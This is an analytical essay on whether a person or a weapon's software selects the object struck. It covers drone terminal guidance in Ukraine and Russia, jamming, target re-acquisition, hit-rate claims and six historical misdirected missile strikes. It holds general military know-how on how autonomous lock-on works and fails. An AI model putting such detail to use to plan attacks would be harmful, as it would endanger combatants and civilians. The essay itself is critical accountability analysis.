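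The labels may hardly matter when people have even more time. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared near friendly soldiers and produced a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Whether the on-screen label was correct, incorrect or absent made no significant difference, even with blurred video. The researchers suggest that the cadets had enough time to judge for themselves. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

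Soldiers don't always trust a targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real one, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026). They tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack might cause a lot of collateral damage. That system supports decisions about targets in general, and its users aren't necessarily watching a missile approach its target.

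Together, the experiments suggest that time and a clear view matter more than whether a box is on the screen. An operator who has watched the road for a minute can treat the box as a hint. If the box appears over a blurred shape three seconds before the last chance to abort, the operator's confirmation is weak evidence that he chose the object.

### Jamming, hills and staying in place

The operator can choose the target only while the link works. An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting on the same frequencies. Jamming doesn't affect an optical fibre, but the fibre can snap, and the missile can't fly further than the length of fibre it carries. The Akeron MP has a range of about 5 kilometres.

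A radio link also needs a fairly clear path between the weapon and the operator's antenna. The curve of the Earth eventually blocks it, but over shorter distances hills and buildings are the usual obstacle. Suppose the antenna is 2 metres above the ground and a 15-metre rise stands a kilometre away. At 5 kilometres from the antenna, the rise hides everything lower than about 67 metres. A drone diving at 45 degrees and 70 kilometres an hour would spend its last five seconds below that line, and the operator would lose the picture just when it showed the most detail. A second aircraft can relay the signal from above. Without a relay, the weapon's own software has to finish the attack or break it off.

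The operator must also keep working until impact. At 150 metres a second, a missile takes 33 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. An Akeron MP gunner can sit behind a ridge, where the truck's crew can't see him, though somebody may have noticed the launch. A soldier holding a laser needs a direct view of the truck, so its crew may see him too. Some armoured vehicles carry sensors that detect a laser and warn the crew, who can then put up smoke or shoot back. If the laser is on a drone, no soldier needs to be in view of the truck, but the enemy may shoot the drone down before the missile arrives.

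A gunner under fire may therefore give up the chance to watch the video and abort, even when his missile allows it. The Akeron MP, for example, has a fire-and-forget mode that lets him lock on, fire and leave.

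## Drones that finish the attack without the link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from a camera in its nose. Both sides in Ukraine fly huge numbers of them carrying explosives. The radio link to the pilot often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target, so more and more of these drones carry a small computer that can steer them the rest of the way.

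*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large installations with powerful generators disrupt radio over wide areas, while portable jammers with a range of about 200 or 300 metres protect a single valuable object. Ukrainian jammers also accidentally cut off Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal as the drone comes down.

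A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss. A working link can also be too slow. CSIS reports link delays of two to three seconds, during which the same truck moves 20 to 30 metres.

Some drones avoid jamming by unrolling an optical fibre, as the Akeron MP missile does, but the weight of the fibre leaves less for explosives and batteries. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules. During a fibre shortage, he called self-guided FPV drones "a real alternative" to fibre drones in a statement quoted by Resilience Media. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the shortage would push units towards self-guided drones anyway.

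Terminal guidance is steering by onboard software over the last stretch of the flight. Sellers and journalists use that phrase, along with "last-mile targeting" and "AI targeting", for software that may follow an object the pilot has marked, find that object again after losing it, or find an object nobody has marked. The lock comes after launch in all three cases, so its timing doesn't show which of these the software did.

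### Following an object the pilot has marked

CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military uses the term "last-mile navigation" for guidance that takes over once the drone is within visual range and the operator has confirmed the target. VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, works this way. The pilot flies to the area and searches the video, which has an enlarged picture in one corner. When he finds his target, he switches on the lock, and the drone flies itself towards the point he selected. He can still adjust its course with a control stick while the link works, but the drone continues the attack if the link is lost.

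VGI-9 also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot can take over on the far side and look for a target. A link may therefore fail and return before anybody has locked onto anything, so an investigator needs to know when it last failed.

The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, consists of a camera and a small computer board. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over. One algorithm tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept adjusting the outline.

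The pilot chooses the truck, and the software then draws the square. If two trucks are close together in the zoomed picture, the square might go around the wrong one, and the pilot can correct this only if he sees it in time. If his video is delayed by two seconds and the link fails within two seconds of the switch, he never sees which truck the software has boxed.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses a simpler form of terminal guidance. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, the operator locks onto a target and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The software doesn't classify the object, so Molniya can't search for tanks by itself, and if the lock slips from a tank to a bus, the software can't detect the error.

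The evidence for the Lancet, a more expensive Russian loitering munition, is less clear. A Lancet operator said that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". But when Lancets reportedly hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person. An aircraft may carry terminal guidance that its operator doesn't use in a particular strike.

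Western companies sell the same function. The American company Anduril says that if the link fails, its Bolt-M drone can keep guiding itself to the target the operator chose. Auterion, which makes drone software, announced in 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. The announcement doesn't show how many of those kits have flown since, or how often the guidance worked.

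In all these designs a person picks the object that is struck, provided the drone stays on it. The best evidence of that choice is the video stored at the pilot's ground station, showing the box around the truck, with a record of the command that put it there. If the lock came after the link failed for the last time, the pilot can't have made it. An earlier lock could be the pilot's, but some software can lock by itself while the link is still working, so the record of the command is needed too.

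The video may not show that the pilot knew what he was marking. The Kyiv Independent writes that a pilot can select anything on the screen, whether a soldier, a bunker or an S-300 air-defence system. A pilot who clicks on a blurred shape still selects one particular object, even if he can't tell what it is.

### Picking up a lost object again

Some trackers search again for an object they have lost. FLIR claims that its drone software can do this even after the target has been completely hidden or the signal lost, by comparing texture, shape and heat. FLIR is also developing a "push-to-learn" feature that would let an operator mark an object during the flight so that the software could learn its appearance for later.

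FLIR, which sells a more expensive product, says that guidance modules costing $100 or less generally use only basic contrast tracking. That description doesn't quite fit the TFL-1, which is in that price range but uses a neural network to outline the target. Buyers would still need a test in which something hides the target.

If the software finds the same truck again, the drone strikes the object the pilot chose. The software will also report a match if it finds a different vehicle, which nobody chose.

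The software searches for a lost target in the same way that a missile searches for a truck among similar vehicles, but usually over a much smaller area. A truck that can move at 10 metres a second and stays hidden for 2.5 seconds must be within 25 metres of where the software lost it. In the invented town with 50 look-alikes per square kilometre, a random choice among the vehicles in that circle would pick the original truck 95 per cent of the time.

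FLIR says that its drone can break off an attack, reposition and attack again. If it returns after a minute, the truck may be 600 metres away. A random choice among the candidates would then be right less than 2 per cent of the time, far less often than after a shorter gap. Software that compares appearances should do better than chance, but it can't select a truck that has stopped out of sight behind a barn.

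It is hard to find out how common re-acquisition is in Ukraine, partly because the word Ukrainian officials use, *donavedennia* (roughly "final guidance"), can cover any of the three jobs. The phrase "automatic target reacquisition" in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an English article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, is probably a translation of the same word. CSIS's accounts of VGI-9 and the TFL-1 describe drones that keep following a target after the link fails, but not drones that find it again after losing sight of it.

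An investigator would need the tracker's record of when it lost the object and when it locked again, with pictures from before and after. The explosion usually destroys this record. The pilot's recording can replace it only if the link was still working, and onboard guidance matters most when the link has failed. Video from a second drone watching the attack would often be the best substitute.

### One approach, from 400 metres

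Suppose a pilot attacks the truck with the torn canvas. His drone flies at 20 metres a second, and its software is set to search again if it loses the truck. Each distance is how far the drone still has to fly. All the figures are illustrative.

| Distance to impact | Time to impact | What happens | What the pilot's recording shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 20 seconds | The pilot marks the truck and the software locks on | The truck in a box |
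| 300 m | 15 seconds | Jamming cuts the link | The last picture of the truck |
| 150 m | 7.5 seconds | The truck goes behind a barn | Nothing |
| 100 m | 5 seconds | A vehicle comes into view and the software locks onto it | Nothing |
| 0 m | 0 seconds | The drone hits that vehicle | Nothing |

The pilot chooses the truck at 400 metres. For the next five seconds he can cancel the attack or move the lock. At 300 metres he can no longer do either, but the drone is still following the truck he chose.

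At 150 metres the software loses track of the truck and can only predict where it will be. If the vehicle that appears at 100 metres is the same truck, the drone strikes the object the pilot chose, although he has seen nothing for 15 seconds. If it is a delivery van of about the same size, the pilot's choice ended at 150 metres, and the software, not a person, selected the van at 100 metres.

A longer-lasting link might not have saved the van. If jamming had cut the link at 50 metres instead, the pilot would have had two and a half seconds of video after the wrong match. With a two-second delay, he would have seen the van in the box for half a second.

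The operator's recording is the same whether the drone hits the truck or the van. An investigator who had only that recording would see a person marking a truck and might conclude that a person chose whatever was struck. The investigator therefore also has to identify the wreck. If it has the truck's torn canvas, the software matched the vehicle the operator marked, but if it is a van, the software made the last selection.

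The pilot or his unit may have had some say in this risk. They may be able to turn re-acquisition off, but then the drone will probably miss whenever the truck goes behind something. If they leave it on, they accept that some attacks will hit a vehicle nobody picked. A unit could reasonably accept that on a road used only by military traffic, but not in a village. But nobody chooses the van by deciding how the drone will handle a lost target.

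### Finding an object nobody has marked

A drone can also carry software that searches the camera image for anything that fits a target profile. If the drone is allowed to attack a match without an operator's confirmation, people have chosen only a kind of object and an area.

ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a module that detects and locks onto targets from 1 kilometre away, according to CSIS. Its software recognizes tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. A pilot could use the civilian labels to avoid those vehicles, or somebody could set the software to attack cars because soldiers often drive them. CSIS writes that the module can fly a preloaded mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without communication. But it also concludes that full autonomy was not yet on the battlefield and that Ukrainian operators still decided whether to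 attack.

Others were similarly sceptical. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote in 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that existing technology consisted of automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking by camera (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

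Since then the reports have become harder to interpret. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence-technology cluster, announced trials of seven companies' guidance modules. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, from the news site Censor.NET, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, "detect and lock onto" a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. RBC-Ukraine's headline was *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, or "The drone finds and destroys the target itself".

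These accounts leave open whether the pilot marked the vehicle, or at least pointed the camera at it, before he let go of the controls. The rules mention only one vehicle. With nothing else to choose from, a drone following a marked object and a drone finding an unmarked one would produce the same result. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how the software would choose on a busy road.

The ministry also said that a human decides whether to use AI. According to RBC-Ukraine, soldiers will decide mission by mission whether to use the guidance. A soldier can make that decision without choosing the object to be struck.

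Accounts of who chooses the targets in long-range attacks also conflict. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Ukraine keeps people choosing the targets of deep strikes because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. An expert quoted by UNN says that AI helps to select targets in practically every published Ukrainian long-range attack on Russian supply lines. The two sources may mean different distances. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a cheap drone with terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away, which is far for an FPV drone but short for a deep strike. UNN's expert may also have been relying on published video, which can show a box around a truck but not whether a pilot or a detector put it there.

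UNN also describes a mixed method in which an operator guides the drone to the target area, and the drone searches for the target by itself if the link then fails. As with Harpy, whether the operator has chosen one vehicle or only a place and a type of target depends on what else in the area would match. In the same article, UNN warns that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could cause such a drone to threaten friendly troops or civilians.

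#### The reported test near Bakhmut

The most direct claim that Ukraine has used drones in this way concerns a single test in 2024. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a New Scientist report by Matthew Sparkes that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. If the report is accurate, people chose an area and a time but barely limited the kinds of targets the drones could attack.

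Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The drones reportedly cut their own link before searching, so they would have sent back no video of the attack. The report of two deaths would have to rest on other evidence, such as video from another drone overhead or intercepted Russian radio traffic.

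Small Wars Journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be literally right, since the defence ministry is recommending the purchase of drones with AI guidance for that stage. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people and adds that officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen it. Such a ban would still allow a drone to finish an attack on a soldier a pilot had marked.

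#### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian forces began to recover in 2025. Ukraine's defence intelligence service said the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. CSIS goes further in its study of Russia than in its earlier one on Ukraine, concluding that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

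The strongest evidence that some drones finish the attack without a link to a pilot comes from the V2U drones that Ukrainians intercepted in 2025. Those from June and July had modems for the mobile-phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The later drones couldn't send video to a pilot, so nobody can have marked an object for them during the flight.

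But this doesn't prove that the software selects vehicles, because a drone without a link could also fly to fixed coordinates, and the V2U needs some of its computing power to navigate without GPS. The software is better evidence. According to CSIS, the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that detects objects in pictures. CSIS also says the drone recognizes objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them, which is odd because YOLOv5 normally assigns each object it detects to a class. An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* claims that the drone looks for matches with preloaded images of vehicle types. If so, its crew chooses a type of target and an area.

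CSIS also relies on an incident in May 2025, in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This was before Ukrainians found the versions without modems. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that early examples carried mobile-network or Wi-Fi equipment, so an operator may have been able to redirect them. People on the ground who saw the drones circling couldn't tell whether a person had ordered it.

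The useful evidence from a V2U without a modem would be its stored mission, including the search area and the classes of object it could attack, and any pictures left in its memory. Ukrainians can examine these only if the drone fails to explode. A missing video doesn't prove that a drone attacked without a link, because an attack by an ordinary FPV drone can also leave no video if the pilot didn't record it or his unit won't release it.

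### How many drones, and how often they hit

Published figures count different things. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some form of AI, according to CSIS, or about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By September 2026, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 models of AI-based systems, over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, and the state marketplace listed 46 AI products, according to defence ministry figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). These later figures show a large industry, but the number of models doesn't establish how many drones are in use.

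The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, and DroneXL writes that last-mile targeting was standard practice by October 2025. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that roughly 20 brigades have the TFL-1 module, but not how many modules each brigade has. DroneXL also reports that the module is now built into the Kolibri, a drone from one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, in a version where a person chooses every target.

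CSIS says Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025. All mass-produced versions of Molniya carry basic guidance, but the figures don't show how many pilots used it. *Threat from the sky*, published by prm.ua, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, said Russia was using a new version of the V2U widely along the whole front, but it gives no number.

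Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 per cent. CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones are enough where eight or nine would otherwise be needed. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its figures imply an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times.

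The Fourth Law's figures are similar. In April 2026, DroneXL repeated a claim that the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, based on what it called preliminary data from brigades. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) cites a company press release of September 2025, which claimed that the TFL-1 made strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, adds that the first ten test launches all hit. A drone with an 80 per cent hit rate would hit all ten times in about one of every nine such series, so the result is consistent with the brigades' figure but adds little evidence for it.

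These comparisons may not count the same flights. The TFL-1 guides a drone over only the last 400 to 500 metres, so it can't help a drone that jamming brings down earlier. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 32 of those hit. The unit could report a hit rate of 80 per cent of locks or 32 per cent of launches. If drones flown by hand hit 20 times per 100 launches, the guidance would have increased hits by 60 per cent, which is useful but much less than the fourfold increase suggested by comparing 80 per cent with 20 per cent.

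Terminal guidance could matter a lot, because jamming may destroy most of the drones. DroneXL cites a report in The Times that jamming causes about 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash before reaching their targets. Terminal guidance can save only drones that would have crashed after lock-on.

The ministry's trials, in which six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, provide a rough check. If every drone had hit half the time, six or more companies would have passed in only about 6 per cent of such trials. A hit rate of 76 per cent would produce six passes on average. The trials therefore support the view that good modules hit well over half the time once they have locked on, at least on a test range. The published rules don't mention jamming, smoke or cover for the vehicle.

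The ministry also says that hits using AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the same increase in strikes, which would include misses. Neither account gives the starting number, and a tenfold rise could come entirely from flying ten times as many guided drones.

A high hit rate also doesn't show that the drones hit what the pilots had marked. CSIS writes that crews expect the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to hit some part of a tank or trench. If a drone loses the marked truck and hits the one behind it, the unit may well record a hit. None of these hit rates comes with a comparison of the marked object and the struck object for each flight, which would be needed to learn how often drones hit what the pilot chose.

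## Recorded strikes and what each shows about choice

The six older strikes below took place between 1982 and 2020, one in a desert and five at sea. Unlike the reported Kargu-2 attacks, each has a date, a place and a known victim. From inquiries, official statements and witness accounts, we can compare, at least roughly, what people chose with what the weapon struck.

### A wrong choice that the missiles carried out exactly

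The fullest record concerns the American Apache crew who fired on American vehicles in 1991. It comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, which had the video and sound recordings from all three helicopters on the mission.

At about 1 a.m. on 17 February, a week before the ground war against Iraq began, the Apaches were looking for Iraqi vehicles that American troops had reported ahead of their front line. The battalion's commander was the gunner in the lead helicopter. He saw two vehicles about 6 kilometres away and measured their position with a laser, and the helicopter's computer stored it. He then called up the stored positions to report this one to the commander on the ground.

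The screen showed three positions. The first, which he had just measured, was within about 300 metres of where the Army later found the wrecks. The second, which he had typed in on the way, was where the troops had reported the enemy. He read out the second one. The screen did not distinguish positions typed in by a gunner from those measured by the laser.

The two positions were about 5.6 kilometres apart. The ground commander recognized the position he heard because his own side had supplied it, and he told the gunner to "take them out". The description also seemed to fit. Ground troops thought they had already hit one of two enemy vehicles with a missile, and the gunner could see two vehicles close together, perhaps moving people from one to the other. A second crew's computer gave a different position, but that crew's gunner suspected that his own equipment was wrong.

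The vehicles were a Bradley, which carries infantry, and an M113 armoured personnel carrier. The gunner's cannon jammed after a few rounds, so he fired a laser-guided Hellfire at each vehicle from about 3.4 kilometres. Each missile hit the vehicle he had aimed at. Two soldiers died and six were wounded. The outcome would have been the same whether each seeker found the laser spot before or after launch.

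While the first missile was in the air, he said, "I hope it's enemy." His pilot told him to stay on the target. He could still have moved the laser spot onto empty sand.

GAO found that human error was the main cause of the attack and that no equipment failure caused it. The Army removed the gunner from command because he joined in the fighting instead of directing it. GAO added that he may have been tired, since he had slept less than three hours the night before, and that the Army's investigation had not considered this.

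The gunner told investigators that he would never have fired on his own and that a senior officer had urged him to. But the ground commander had approved an attack on two enemy vehicles at a place more than 5 kilometres from the Bradley. He did not choose the Bradley, which only the gunner had in his sights. When several people share a decision, an investigator has to ask which of them chose the object that was struck.

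Two days earlier, another gunner in the same battalion had also mistaken a Bradley for an enemy vehicle and fired a Hellfire at it, in daylight and clear weather. He had found the Bradley through the main sight but had mistakenly left the missile set to follow the sight in his helmet. The missile missed because of this, which probably saved the people in the Bradley.

### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

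The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a British container ship carrying helicopters and stores during the Falklands War. One of her officers later reconstructed her loss from ships' logs, the official Board of Inquiry's report and letters from witnesses. He is the author of Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*

On 25 May 1982, two Argentine pilots flew low towards the British fleet, each carrying one Exocet, a French-built anti-ship missile. They climbed twice to use their radars and on the second climb found two large ships behind a smaller one. They selected the largest, released both missiles from less than 30 miles away and turned back. Brooks concludes that they probably selected the aircraft carrier HMS *Hermes*, because she was bigger than *Atlantic Conveyor* and both ships were at the same angle to the aircraft's radars.

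The missiles flew at about 10 miles a minute under inertial guidance. Their seekers would have switched on about 5 miles from where *Hermes* should have been, so they had roughly half a minute to find her. By then the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, which lay in between, had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that can look like a ship on radar. Brooks thinks the seekers probably locked onto the chaff for a moment, lost it as they flew through it, then searched again. *Hermes* was now bow-on to them and trailing chaff of her own, while *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning side-on and gave a larger radar echo. A lookout on *Hermes* saw a missile that was coming towards his ship swing away and hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, where twelve people died.

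She was side-on because *Hermes* had ordered her to turn that way. Under the agreed plan, she would point her stern at any missile to make her echo smaller. These missiles came from a bearing of 310 degrees, so she should have steered 130, but the order was to steer 040, at right angles to their path. Brooks suggests, only as a possibility, that somebody garbled an instruction to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have taken her from her heading of 170 to 130. Woodward, the British admiral, told Brooks that he would never have approved turning the ship into danger.

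Woodward's book and a secret briefing for the prime minister say that *Ambuscade* was the target and that her chaff saved her. A web page on the missile's combat record, *Exocet AM.39 / MM.40*, follows that version and counts the attack as one "which was successfully defended". The two versions differ on which warship the pilots had selected, but in both, the missiles' seekers found *Atlantic Conveyor* after the chaff without a pilot selecting her.

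The pilots saw only echoes on a radar screen, so a third possibility is that the largest echo was *Atlantic Conveyor* all along. In that case they chose the ship their missiles struck but, like the Apache gunner, were wrong about what it was. The lookout's account counts against this, and so does a report from radar operators on *Hermes* that the missiles had locked onto their ship first.

*Ambuscade*'s crew wanted the missiles to lose their target. They had no control over what the seekers would find next.

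### Two exercises that killed people

In December 1988, an American fighter fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile without a warhead at an old hull the US Navy was using as a target off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the *Jag Vivek*, an Indian freighter, and killed a crewman. The Navy said the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target", according to Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988).

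This is the clearest of the cases at sea because the Navy, which fired the missile, said publicly what it had aimed at and that the seeker had homed in on a different object. The Navy had a motive to blame the missile or the freighter rather than its own pilot, but a crew on an exercise had no reason to fire at a merchant ship.

The pilot chose the hull that the missile struck, regardless of why the ship was there, which was the subject of the argument at the time. The Navy said she was in restricted waters. Her captain said he had followed a course the Navy gave him and had heard 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). At 15 knots, a freighter covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes, so if nobody had checked her position since that message, the Navy's information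 about it would have been 10 miles out of date when the pilot fired. The Navy promised to investigate.

During an exercise near the port of Jask on 10 May 2020, the Iranian support vessel *Konarak* towed a practice target into position. The frigate *Jamaran* then fired an anti-ship missile that struck the *Konarak*, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. Iranian state television blamed the *Konarak* for "not creating enough distance between itself and the target", according to The Jakarta Post's *19 dead as Iran warship hit by friendly fire in tense Gulf* (2020).

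Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) says that the missile locked onto the *Konarak* instead of the target. That is a natural reading of the official explanation, since the ship's distance from the target would matter most if the seeker had to tell the two apart. But the television statement mentions only the distance, and the armed forces called the event an "accident" and announced technical investigations. DefenseMirror's *Iranian Vessel Sinks During Anti Ship Missile Testing 19 Dead* says that the frigate fired too early. Both accounts could be true, because the *Konarak* would still have been beside the target if the frigate fired early. It is also possible that somebody on the frigate marked the wrong echo on a radar screen, in which case a person picked the *Konarak* by mistake.

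### A missile that nobody meant to fire

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese warship docked at a naval base in Kaohsiung launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, when the crew were supposed to be simulating a launch. According to court findings reported by Liberty Times Net, a chief petty officer asked for four safety connectors for the test. The lieutenant in charge of weapons agreed, although only two of the missiles aboard had the test and training sets installed.

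The missile flew about 75 kilometres, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), and about two minutes later it hit a Taiwanese fishing boat. It went through the boat's superstructure without exploding, killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured the three others aboard. The court sentenced the chief petty officer to two years in prison and the lieutenant to 14 months.

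Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that Taiwan's defence ministry blamed the accident on a series of missteps and breaches of procedure. All of those happened in port, and they explain why the missile left the ship but not why it hit that boat. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* says that the missile homed in on the boat, as it was designed to do with ships.

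A rough calculation supports this. Suppose there was one boat, 20 metres long, for every 100 square kilometres of sea, and the missile flew straight ahead at the height of a boat's superstructure for the whole 75 kilometres. It would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting a boat by accident. The density and length are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for chance to be the better explanation, so the seeker very probably found the boat. No person had selected a target, since nobody meant to attack anything.

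### A merchant ship off Lebanon

On 14 July 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, a missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four sailors. A second missile sank the *Moonlight*, a Cambodian-flagged merchant ship, about 60 kilometres off the coast. Its 12 Egyptian crew members survived. An Israeli admiral confirmed both strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile*.

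Writers often cite the *Moonlight* as a ship that a seeker locked onto by mistake. *Hanit Analysis*, a presentation from the naval wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, says that one missile missed the *Hanit*, locked onto the *Moonlight* and hit her. A 2006 U.S. Naval Institute article gives a different order for the missiles, citing indications that the first was fired high to distract the *Hanit*'s defences and that this missile struck the merchant ship.

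The *Hanit* was about 10 miles out, and the *Moonlight* was more than 40 kilometres beyond her. A missile that missed the *Hanit* could have flown that far. But neither account comes from the people who fired, and coastal radars reportedly supplied the firing crew's targeting data. An operator may have mistaken the *Moonlight*'s radar echo for a second Israeli warship and aimed at her deliberately. The strike is well established, but nobody has shown whether a person or the missile's seeker selected the ship, so the strike can't count as an example of either.

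### A wrong choice and no choice

| Strike | What people had chosen | Who or what picked the object struck | Where the error arose | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American vehicles, 1991 | The two vehicles in the gunner's sight | The gunner | Before launch, when he misread their position | 2 |
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | A warship, probably *Hermes* | Probably the missiles' seekers | In flight, after the chaff | 12 |
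| *Jag Vivek*, 1988 | An old hull used as a target | The seeker, according to the US Navy | In flight, with a freighter near the missile's path | 1 |
| *Konarak*, 2020 | A practice target | Probably the seeker | The vessel was too close to the target, or the frigate fired too early | 19 |
| Fishing boat, 2016 | Nothing | Very probably the seeker | In port, during a simulated launch | 1 |
| *Moonlight*, 2006 | Not known | Not known | Not known | 0 |

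The Apache gunner chose wrongly, while the Harpoon pilot never chose the *Jag Vivek* at all, and this difference matters most for prevention. A more accurate missile would still have killed the two soldiers, but a clearer screen or a second crew that trusted its own reading might have saved them. The freighter would have been in just as much danger if the Harpoon pilot had identified the old hull perfectly. Somebody needed to keep other ships out of the seeker's reach, or to see what it had locked onto in time to stop the missile.

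The two kinds of error also leave different evidence. The Apache recordings preserved what the gunner saw, what he said and the numbers on his screen, so GAO could trace his mistake to a single line of text. For the missiles at sea, the public record contains no image of what any seeker detected. The conclusion that a seeker selected the ship is based on what the crew had aimed at, where the missile ended up and sometimes what a witness saw it do. This evidence is good for the *Jag Vivek* but weaker for the *Konarak*.

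### What six cases can prove

The *Jag Vivek* case alone shows that a missile can leave the target a person chose and strike something that nobody chose. The other cases make it harder to dismiss as a freak event, because they involve different missiles and four countries' forces, and span nearly four decades.

These six strikes can't show how often a seeker picks the target, because all six are on the list only because something went wrong. Working out a rate requires a count of all firings, including the ones that went as planned. A partial count exists for Argentina's air-launched Exocets in 1982. By Brooks' account, pilots fired two on 4 May, at HMS *Sheffield*, and two on 25 May. The missiles in each pair flew together and met the same conditions, so each pair counts as one attack. In one of the two attacks, the missiles hit a ship that the pilots probably hadn't selected. With so few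 attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

Such failures are also more likely to make news when the victim is neutral or friendly. If a missile switches from one enemy warship to the next in line, the crew may report a hit, and the other side doesn't know which ship they meant to strike. A missile that follows chaff into the sea counts as a miss. Seekers therefore probably lock onto objects nobody chose more often than published cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

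Some of the missiles are also old designs, and a modern seeker may be much better at distinguishing a freighter from a warship, but only if somebody has given it a description that separates the two. The *Konarak*'s case suggests that in 2020 a navy was still relying on distance to keep its own sailors safe.

### From open water to roads

The objects a missile could strike at sea are usually few, large and far apart. The *Jag Vivek* was in an area of several thousand square miles that the Navy had closed to merchant ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. Even so, that one freighter put a wrong object within the seeker's reach. In the invented town used earlier, a circle only 300 metres in radius held about 14 vehicles that a seeker couldn't tell from the right one. A weapon that searched a town as these missiles searched the sea would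 very likely lock on to the wrong object much more often.

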